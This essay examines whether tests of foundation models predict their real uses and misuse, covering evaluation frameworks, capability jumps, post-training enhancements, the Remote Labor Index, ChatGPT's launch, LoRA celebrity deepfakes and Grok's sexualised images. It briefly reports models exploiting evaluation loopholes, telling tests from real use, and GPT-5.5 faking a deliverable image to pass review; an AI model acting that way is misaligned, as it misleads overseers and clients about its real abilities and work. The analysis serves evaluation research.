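# Predicting the uses and misuse of foundation models from tests of the model alone

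## What does it mean to predict a model's uses from tests of the model alone?

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on foundation models. Before releasing a model, the developer usually tests it with exam questions and programming problems, and has experts try to get dangerous help from it. Government institutes and outside researchers also run their own tests.

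Many of these tests are not designed for a particular user or product. Companies and governments still rely on them in part when they decide about releases, and those decisions depend on what people will do with the model. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and concluded that results on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test tasks, do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. We still need to work out what a test of the model alone could forecast, and how anyone would know whether the forecast had come true.

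### Models, products and uses

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is an unfinished, common base from which others build systems for particular tasks. One of their examples was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could take up a new task from a plain description in the prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do that or expected that it would. This openness makes a model's uses hard to forecast. Bommasani and colleagues observed that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about that of a model that people might adapt in many unforeseen ways.

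Downstream use is what people and firms do with a model after release, directly or through products that run on it. Misuse is using a model to cause harm or to break its developer's terms of use. A base-level evaluation tests the model itself, without assuming a particular application, user or setting.

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, shows how a model, a product built on it and the uses of that product can differ. The model is Claude, and the product is a command-line tool that software engineers use to delegate routine programming to Claude. Anthropic expected developers to use the tool for coding. They did, but they soon used it for almost everything else as well, according to *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a later product. In a post that the technology news site VentureBeat reproduced, Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny wrote that people had used it to research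 holidays, recover wedding photos from a hard drive, monitor plant growth and control an oven.

A programming test would have measured a real ability of Claude's but given no information about its use with ovens. Even a much broader test that covered holiday planning would have shown only that the model could plan holidays, not that people would use a programmer's tool to do it. Cherny attributed the variety of uses to the strength of the agent software and the underlying model. He may be right, but he explained the uses after they had appeared, and his explanation would have fitted almost any other list of uses equally well.

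### What testers can learn without a user

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, drew a line between what testers can evaluate in a "base system" and what they can evaluate only among people. By a base system they mean a model, along with components such as its training data, that has no predetermined application. They put seven kinds of impact on this side of the line:

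- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- disparate performance (worse results for some groups or languages than for others)
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content

On the other side they put five: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

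The two lists overlap, and each of the seven categories connects to at least one of the five. For example, an engineer can measure the electricity a model uses per answer without knowing what anyone will ask it, but the strain on a river that cools a data centre depends on how many people use the model and where the machines are. Solaiman and colleagues say that tests without context give only narrow insights, but they still see a point in running them, partly because some patterns are unacceptable in any context.

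Their seven categories have no heading for skills such as hacking, which developers now test for separately. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Google DeepMind, includes such skills in a scheme of three layers. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts. The human interaction layer covers what people manage to do with the model and how it affects them. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

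Their worked example was misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on the reader, the application, and whether the application labels synthetic content. Damage to public trust in the media also depends on other factors, including whether a society has institutions that check facts.

This scheme in effect splits the "people and society" half of the earlier division into human interaction and systemic effects. The split is useful for prediction because researchers can study human interaction before release, with volunteers in a laboratory. They mostly can't study systemic effects until many people use the model, although a developer can get an early look by releasing it in stages, running simulations, or comparing it with similar technologies. Weidinger and colleagues regard capability tests as a critical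 but insufficient early indicator of harm. When they collected the evaluations of generative AI systems that they knew of up to October 2023, they found that most covered the capability layer, which is the furthest from use, and few covered the other two.

### From "can it?" to "does anyone?"

For misuse, *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes asking, in order, whether an AI system is capable of a given harmful use at all (plausibility), how well it performs that use (performance), and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use). Someone must first think of the harmful use. Experts and the record of how people misused earlier systems can suggest candidates, but harms that nobody thinks of will not be tested.

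A single success is enough to show that Y is plausible. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries before the model is released, and other AI models can do some of the probing. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have lacked the right prompt, the right tools or the patience to let it try again. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, where elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability. They mention a study in which putting the words "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance. As a partial remedy, they suggest a safety margin. If a model falls just short of Y, and later enhancements such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) could close the gap, testers may still count Y as plausible.

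Performance has to be measured repeatedly, and benchmarks do this cheaply. Experiments with people cost more but are closer to real use. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by humans and some by a language model. The legislators replied to the model's letters only a few per cent less often. This is evidence about how well a campaign of fake constituents might work, but not about whether anyone would run one.

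A would-be wrongdoer also has alternatives, so a high score may matter little. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other means they have, so researchers must compare the two to measure it. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the result attracted policymakers and the press. The students did not compare the chatbot with tools such as Google, so the exercise could not show uplift. Marginal risk is a similar measure for society as a whole. It is the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

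Most methods for measuring performance work before release. But uplift studies are not strictly base-level evaluations, because the experimenter has to decide who the users are, what they want to achieve and what they would use without the model. If the real users are more skilled than the volunteers, or want something else, the measured uplift may not apply to them.

Direct evidence of how a model is used comes only after release, from companies that monitor their own services, journalists and other investigators who work with public material, and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry recommend looking at the application, the actor and the frequency, and they illustrate why with an imaginary case. Testers worry that terrorists will ask a model to help design a new chemical weapon. Instead, the terrorists use it to plan the timing and logistics of an attack, or the request for help with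 chemistry comes from a state with few chemists of its own. In either case, the testers were right about what the model could do but failed to predict how it would be used.

Encryption is an example from before modern AI. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into US networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide from the police.

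Records of observed use are also incomplete, because people who misuse models hide it. If those who escape notice differ systematically from those investigators catch, collecting more cases of detected misuse will not correct the bias.

### Four different forecasts

A statement such as "this model poses a fraud risk" can mean any of four forecasts. The table lists them for email fraud, and the rate in the second row is invented.

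| Forecast | Example | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model can write a convincing message in a bank's name when someone competent tries to make it do so | Tests with thorough elicitation |
| Rate of behaviour | The model complies with one such request in a hundred | The rate in real conversations |
| Choice of use | Fraudsters adopt the model, and use it to write these messages | Usage logs, investigations, incident records |
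| Resulting harm | Victims lose more money than they would have lost without the model | Loss figures, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise |

Ability and rate of behaviour are both facts about how a model responds, but one can change without the other. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. How people choose to use a model depends on their aims and on the other tools available to them. The amount of harm also depends on the victims and on whoever protects them, such as a bank that stops a suspicious payment.

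It is tempting to run the four together, so that a model which can do something will do it, people will want it to, and damage will follow. Good evidence for each step would not be enough to justify the whole chain, according to Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. The paper puts the point in symbols:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence for C for the purpose at hand. The right-hand side combines the inferences, with C₁ first and then C₂. The combined inference can lack support even when C₁ and C₂ each have it, because the second study may have looked at a different product, different people, a different outcome or a different period. This difference is easy to miss when both studies use the same phrase, such as "legal reasoning". Combining the two inferences requires evidence about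 the link between them.

Reynolds gives an example from legal research. Vendors advertised AI research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false answers) because the tools based their answers on retrieved documents. Magesh and colleagues tested the tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### How to tell that a forecast has succeeded

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome it stands for. A driving test has predictive validity if people who pass have fewer accidents than people who fail would have had. Consistent scores don't guarantee this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, points out that a benchmark can give the same score each time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure. Predictive validity also depends on the outcome being predicted. The same score may be good evidence about more questions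 of the same type but poor evidence about open-ended professional work.

To measure a test's predictive validity, researchers need outcomes as well as scores, and they often lack the outcomes. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), researchers rarely check benchmarks against the deployment results those benchmarks are supposed to represent. For loss of control, in which AI systems would come to operate outside anyone's control, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omits the comparison with a known standard because none has been established.

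Elsewhere, experts disagree about the outcome itself. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an evaluation of language models' safety in mental health in which three certified psychiatrists' ratings had an intraclass correlation between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement. When experts agree so little about what counts as safe, it is hard to say what a test score should predict.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) offers a workable way to check forecasts of measurable outcomes. The developer states before release how often it expects each kind of misbehaviour, then compares those rates with what users encounter. Other forecasts can be checked the same way if the forecaster names the outcome, the users and the period in advance, and somebody measures the outcome by means other than the original test. A useful forecast should also be more accurate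 than a simple one, such as that people will use the new model exactly as they used the last.

The forecast must also be able to turn out wrong. Good enough records could refute "Fraudsters will hold more than 1% of accounts within a year," which is a claim about use. "People could use this model for fraud" is a claim about ability, and it may remain true even if no fraud is ever found.

Forecasts of harm are the hardest to score because a warning may prevent the harm it predicts. The developer may add safeguards in response, or banks may tighten their checks. If the harm doesn't occur in the year after release, we can therefore conclude little about the quality of the warning unless we also know how the developer and others responded to it.

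## Do tests of a model show what it can do once people adapt it?

Ability should be the easiest of the four things to forecast from a test, because the tester can watch the model succeed or fail. But a score only describes the model as the tester ran it. Users later run it with different prompts and software, often with more computing time, and on tasks nobody tried before release. The score may then turn out to be too low, or it may be too high because test questions are usually tidier than the work people want done.

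### Smooth averages, sudden abilities

Before training a language model, a developer can predict fairly precisely how good it will be on average. During training the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how far off its predictions are. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gathered evidence that loss falls along a regular curve as developers add computing power, training data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The curve is a power law. For computing power C it has roughly the form

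L(C) = a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, and a and b are constants that the developer estimates from smaller models. Every tenfold increase in C lowers the loss by the same proportion, provided that data and parameters grow in step. This makes a large training run a safer investment, since the developer knows roughly what average performance the money will buy.

Individual abilities improved much less regularly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single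 day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

Part of the abruptness may come from the marking, as Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in a 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole sum right with probability p³, so scores of 0.8%, 8% and 80% on whole sums correspond to a p of about 0.20, 0.43 and 0.93. A score that jumps suddenly when we mark whole sums therefore rises much more evenly when we mark digits. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models with partial credit, the jump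 became a gradual rise.

Partial credit can give a developer early warning, because it can show an ability developing before the model completes a single task. It makes less difference to the people affected. Someone who uses a model for bookkeeping needs every digit to be correct, so for them the ability still appears quickly.

The developer also has to think of a task before testing for it. Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict if a defendant would commit another crime, a task they believe nobody should give to a language model. They showed the models 50 examples with known outcomes, then described other defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program built for that purpose. The model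 also had a similar racial bias. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had trained the model to predict reoffending, and an ordinary set of tests would not have revealed that it could.

In another experiment, Ganguli and colleagues asked models to predict how people would rate films. The typical error, on a scale of one to five, fell steadily from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. A simple popularity ranking had an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system 0.82. They extended the trend and estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system, so they thought no one was likely to sell a language-model recommender for several years. They noted that a model fine-tuned for the task might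 have given a different answer. Even a smooth trend forecasts only how models will perform if people keep using them in the same way.

### How a model improves after the test

A post-training enhancement is anything that raises a model's capability after the main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted these enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompting, agent software, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they converted each gain into the extra training that would have achieved the same thing. If a model trained with computing power C does as well with the enhancement as a model trained with C′ does without it, then

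compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The table gives one example of each kind of enhancement from Davidson and colleagues. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved performance on the benchmark used as much as training with five times the computation would.

| Enhancement | Comparison | Gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A model with 6.7 billion parameters, a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat the 175-billion GPT-3 on facts, maths and dates | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
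| Prompting | The prompt asked the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Agent software | GPT-3.5, in software that let it test and revise its code, beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A 6-billion model made 100 attempts at each maths problem and a second model picked the best; together they beat a 175-billion model | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
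| Fine-tuning data | An 8-billion model, fine-tuned on carefully cleaned science papers, beat a 540-billion model on hard maths | Over 67 | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements surveyed had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The computing power used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. Thousands of people could therefore afford to improve a leading model, even though only a few companies can train one.

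The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the figures from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose benchmarks on which their methods did well. A gain may also look large only because extra training does little to improve scores on that benchmark. Most enhancements help only with certain tasks, as a calculator helps with arithmetic but not translation. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that the gains shrink when people combine several enhancements for the same task. Even allowing for these limits, a test of the bare model in 2023 would have missed much of what its users could soon get from it.

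Bengio and colleagues have since found that improvements in capability increasingly come from these techniques, which are applied after the initial training. One of them lets a model use more computing power to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It has brought especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Developers now build some of these techniques into a model before release, so a test of a current model already includes them, though the agent software around the model still varies.

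Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on real freelance projects with two kinds of agent software. GPT-5 completed 0.8% of the projects to a professional standard when it worked through a graphical desktop, and 1.7% when it worked by typing commands. The score doubled, but this was a difference of about two projects out of 240.

### Leaving a margin

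Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers apply the best available enhancements when testing for a dangerous ability, and treat the result as a lower bound because better enhancements will follow. Like Goldstein and Sastry, they favour a safety margin, with protective measures starting below the level of ability that the developer considers dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached the threshold for concern if it passed at least half of the tasks.

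A pass mark of 10% may seem too low, but users can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Someone who can recognise a right answer, for example by running a piece of code, can keep trying until one works. A 10% success rate is much less useful to someone who can't tell which answers are right, or who would be seriously harmed by a failure.

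It is harder to know how wide the margin should be, and GPT-3's addition scores show how a margin could be too narrow. OpenAI trained all sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the 175-billion version took about 13 times as much computing power to train as the 13-billion version. The larger model's accuracy was 80%, compared with 8% for the smaller one. If someone found an enhancement for addition with a compute-equivalent gain of 13, which is well within the range that Davidson and colleagues reported, the smaller model would go from just below a 10% pass mark to 80%. Addition is an extreme case, which Ganguli and colleagues chose because the jump was so large. But a developer who sets a margin for a dangerous skill usually doesn't know whether that skill will behave like addition or like film ratings.

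Davidson and colleagues point out that the margin can be smaller if the developer monitors how people use the model after release and restricts risky enhancements as they appear. This works only while the developer controls access to the model.

Some companies have been cautious when tests left them unsure. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

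### High scores and useful work

Someone estimating how much paid work a model could take over has more reason to worry that tests overstate its abilities than that they understate them, the danger discussed so far.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests models on paid work more directly than most benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers or got permission to use them. Each of the 240 projects consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The professionals spent a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours on each project, and the median price was $200.

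An AI system gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer. Evaluators judged 46% of the AI systems' deliverables to be poor quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One system produced an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

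*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, compares the Remote Labor Index with GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. Both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work, and both use human experts as judges. By February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval tasks, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%.

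Part of the gap between 74% and 4% comes from the kind of work. GDPval tasks take people about seven hours and mostly involve research and writing, which language models are good at. The index consists mainly of multimedia projects, because evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. The gap therefore doesn't measure the distance between tests and reality, but it does show that a high score on one sample of professional work may be a poor guide to the level of performance on another.

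The 2.5% may have been too low. Brand and Burnham reported that the first evaluations gave each model one hour, in an environment with little relevant software installed. This was a poor way to find out what the models could do on projects that had taken people days. The organisers later extended the time and added software, but Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the one-hour limit was probably not the main reason for the low scores.

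The scores then rose quickly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter on AI research, gave the best result in July 2026 as 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts it at 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. By then the evaluators were running models in agent software that programmers use every day, on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. They had also added a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. They introduced the new setup and the new models together, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from each.

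Evaluators had already found a sign of progress in 2025. They had also compared pairs of AI deliverables to see which came closer to what the client wanted, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. The professionals' work was rated 1,000 and the AI systems between 411 and 509, with newer models generally ahead of older ones. Like partial credit for addition, these ratings showed improvement on projects that the systems still failed, but not when the systems would start to succeed.

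Two simpler ways to forecast the scores did badly. One was to have an AI judge mark the projects. The Center for AI Safety calibrated such a judge so that its average pass rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed far too many of the newer models' projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. GPT-5.5 had faked one picture of a redesigned bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening the crude, untextured 3D model. The other was to assume that projects that take people longer are harder for AI. That works for programming, but on the index the success rate did not fall as human working time rose.

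In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. The table shows that result next to other scores from *Claude Fable 5.2* and scores for two of the company's earlier models.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 65.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, Elo rating) | 1669 | 1800 | 1785 |
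| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% |

It would have been hard to guess from the first three rows alone that Fable 5.2 could do about twice as many freelance projects as the other two models. On the AA-Briefcase rating it was even slightly behind Opus 5.5. But the contrast is smaller if we count failures. Fable 5.2 had about 35% fewer failures than Fable 5.1 on OSWorld, 25% fewer on Humanity's Last Exam and 29% fewer on the index. Measured this way, the improvement is fairly similar across the tests. The share of the work the model can do still varies from test to test, because scores on some tests started much closer to the maximum. Benchmark scores are therefore better for predicting whether a new model will be more useful than the last one than for predicting how useful it will be.

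Even a perfect score on the index would leave much of a freelancer's job untested. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and each brief contains everything needed for the job. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but mainly on self-contained tasks that people hand over. If models mastered those tasks, they argue, workers would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do. A test of finished deliverables can't confirm this forecast.

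Uneven capabilities help explain this evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors during long tasks. An architectural project may require all three of these weaker skills. Tests can also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

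Epoch AI has since tested six models on tasks that its own staff do (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Epoch is one small organisation judging by its own standards, and a model that falls short of a good employee may still save that employee hours. But a trial like this can show an employer how well a model does the employer's own tasks, which the general index can't.

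## Do a model's design and terms of release show what it will be used for?

Besides a model's test scores, a developer knows before release whether the model produces text or pictures, what it will cost, which requests it refuses, and whether people will reach it through a chat window or through code. The developer also decides whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download and change them. Some of these features rule out certain uses. For example, a text-only model can't edit a photograph to make someone appear naked, whatever its test scores. It is harder to say whether these features also show which of the remaining uses people will take up.

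### A chat window for an existing kind of model

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the team that developed it, told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, in an interview that nobody at the company had been that excited about GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT ran on, because OpenAI had already finished training the much stronger GPT-4. Thirty or forty friends and family members had tried the chat model before the release, and he said they basically liked it but none of them raved about it.

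Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2024) that OpenAI had models that could follow plain instructions before ChatGPT. Its base models often needed elaborate prompts with examples, while these newer models could respond to a direct question. According to TwinMind's summary of the interview, OpenAI offered the newer models through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

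OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT's launch to be small. According to a press account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the company hadn't wanted "to oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

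Schulman was "really surprised" by the reception of ChatGPT, which he thought caught on because people found it easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. If he is right, use grew enormously because access changed, while ability stayed nearly the same. ChatGPT would probably have scored about the same on a benchmark as the models developers already had, and all of them would have scored below the unreleased GPT-4.

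The comparison isn't perfect. ChatGPT was also free, and Schulman also thought that it might have been just reliable enough, because it made fewer things up, and that people learned from watching each other use it. The bigger problem for forecasting use from design is that nobody seems to have predicted ChatGPT's success from its ease of use, even though ease of use helps to explain it. The OpenAI employees who placed bets could know about the chat window as well as the model, and even the most optimistic of them guessed at least ten times too low. The friends and family had used the product itself, and they don't seem to have predicted its success either.

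The chat window also gave little idea of what people would do with ChatGPT. According to a history of the launch on the website techyes (2024), the team debated a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and Schulman argued for keeping the focus broad. A narrower tool would have given at least some basis for predicting how people would use it.

### Open image models and deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic picture, video or recording of an identifiable person. Sexual deepfakes are the strongest case for predicting use from design, because people wanted them before the models existed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that people already made such pictures with Photoshop. The models made them easier to produce.

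Users of a closed image model send requests to the developer's service, which can refuse them or filter the results, while users of an open model can download the weights and run the model on their own computers without a filter. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion made open image models popular from 2022, and Black Forest Labs released another, Flux, in August 2024.

Users can teach an open model a particular face by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights. LoRA leaves each table W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

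W′ = W + BA

Training changes only B and A. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 96,000, about 1% as many. Training therefore needs much less memory and produces a small file that people can share and attach to the original model. According to online guides and model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues found, training takes about 20 pictures of the person, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some home computers have.

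Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that nearly all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, usually named in the title. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four-fifths also had a LoRA tag. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

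A fairly small group of 2,804 uploaders made the models. About half of them had shared a single model, while one person had shared 975.

Hawkins and colleagues then took 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models of all kinds. They left out rarely downloaded variants and judged from each variant's name and description whether it was meant to depict a real person. About 96% of the deepfake variants depicted women. The table gives the number of deepfake variants and their share of all variants examined.

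| Model family | On Hugging Face | On Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

A forecaster in 2022 could have correctly predicted that people would use open image models to make deepfakes of women, but could not have predicted how common this would be from open weights alone. Stable Diffusion and Flux both have open weights and work with LoRA, yet the share of variants on Civitai made for such deepfakes was three times as high for Flux. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the Flux variants all came from the model's first few months. Flux also made better pictures and was easier to fine-tune. The number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped in the month Flux was released, but since both improvements came at once, we can't tell from the jump which mattered more.

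The choice of website seems to have mattered at least as much. The gap in the table is somewhat misleading, because the researchers counted only LoRA models on Civitai but a wider range on Hugging Face. The sites also had different rules. Hugging Face banned content published without its subjects' consent, though it still hosted nearly 200 deepfake variants. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by advertising the model with a clothed picture.

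Civitai was much stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic pictures of minors, and the site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Written terms are weak evidence of how a model will be used unless the forecaster also knows how the host enforces them.

These counts cover models, and nobody knows how many images people made with them. Someone who downloads a model once can make any number of images on a private computer, and people also share models in closed groups.

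### Grok, and the warnings beforehand

A closed model can produce sexual deepfakes too if its developer doesn't prevent it. On 4 August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that allowed nudity. The next day a journalist at The Verge reported that the first time she used it, it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift, though she hadn't asked for nudity. Google's and OpenAI's video generators had safeguards against this. On 7 August xAI made the tool free for everyone.

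A week later 15 organisations wrote to American law enforcement officials and the Federal Trade Commission in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). When they tested the tool, it did not offer the Spicy option for real photos that users uploaded, but they warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Safety teams at X, Elon Musk's social network, also repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*.

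Newswav reports that on 29 December X gave users a feature for altering real photos. They could ask Grok's public account to change a picture, and it would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times report, compares the nine days from that date with the nine days before. The number of images Grok posted rose about 14-fold, from 311,762 to more than 4.4 million.

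Two organisations estimated how many of the images were sexual. The New York Times used one AI model to pick out pictures of women from 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies about 3 million. Its count included men and children, as well as people in underwear or swimwear.

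The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because it found so few, chance alone could make that estimate about 20% too high or too low, but the total would still be in or near the tens of thousands.

The August letter was a good forecast in that it named the use, the victims and the condition under which the use would spread. It was also testable, since it would have been wrong if people had been able to edit real photos and few had asked for sexual ones. But it gave no date or number, and it concerned a video option in Grok Imagine, while the flood of sexual images came from picture editing on X. We also notice this warning because it came true. To know how reliable such warnings are, someone would have to collect the ones that didn't.

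Price alone would have been a poor predictor of the surge in images. Grok Imagine had been free since August, but the surge began almost five months later, when people could edit each other's photos in public on X. Price did matter in combination with the other factors, since the number of images fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January. The new feature and Musk's picture came two days apart, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise each caused.

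Testers could not have got the same warning from a higher image-quality score. Tools for undressing people in photos already existed, but Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that none had been so easy to use or so closely integrated with a large platform. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. A tester could have learned more by asking Grok to undress a stranger in an uploaded photo, then considering how many people used X.

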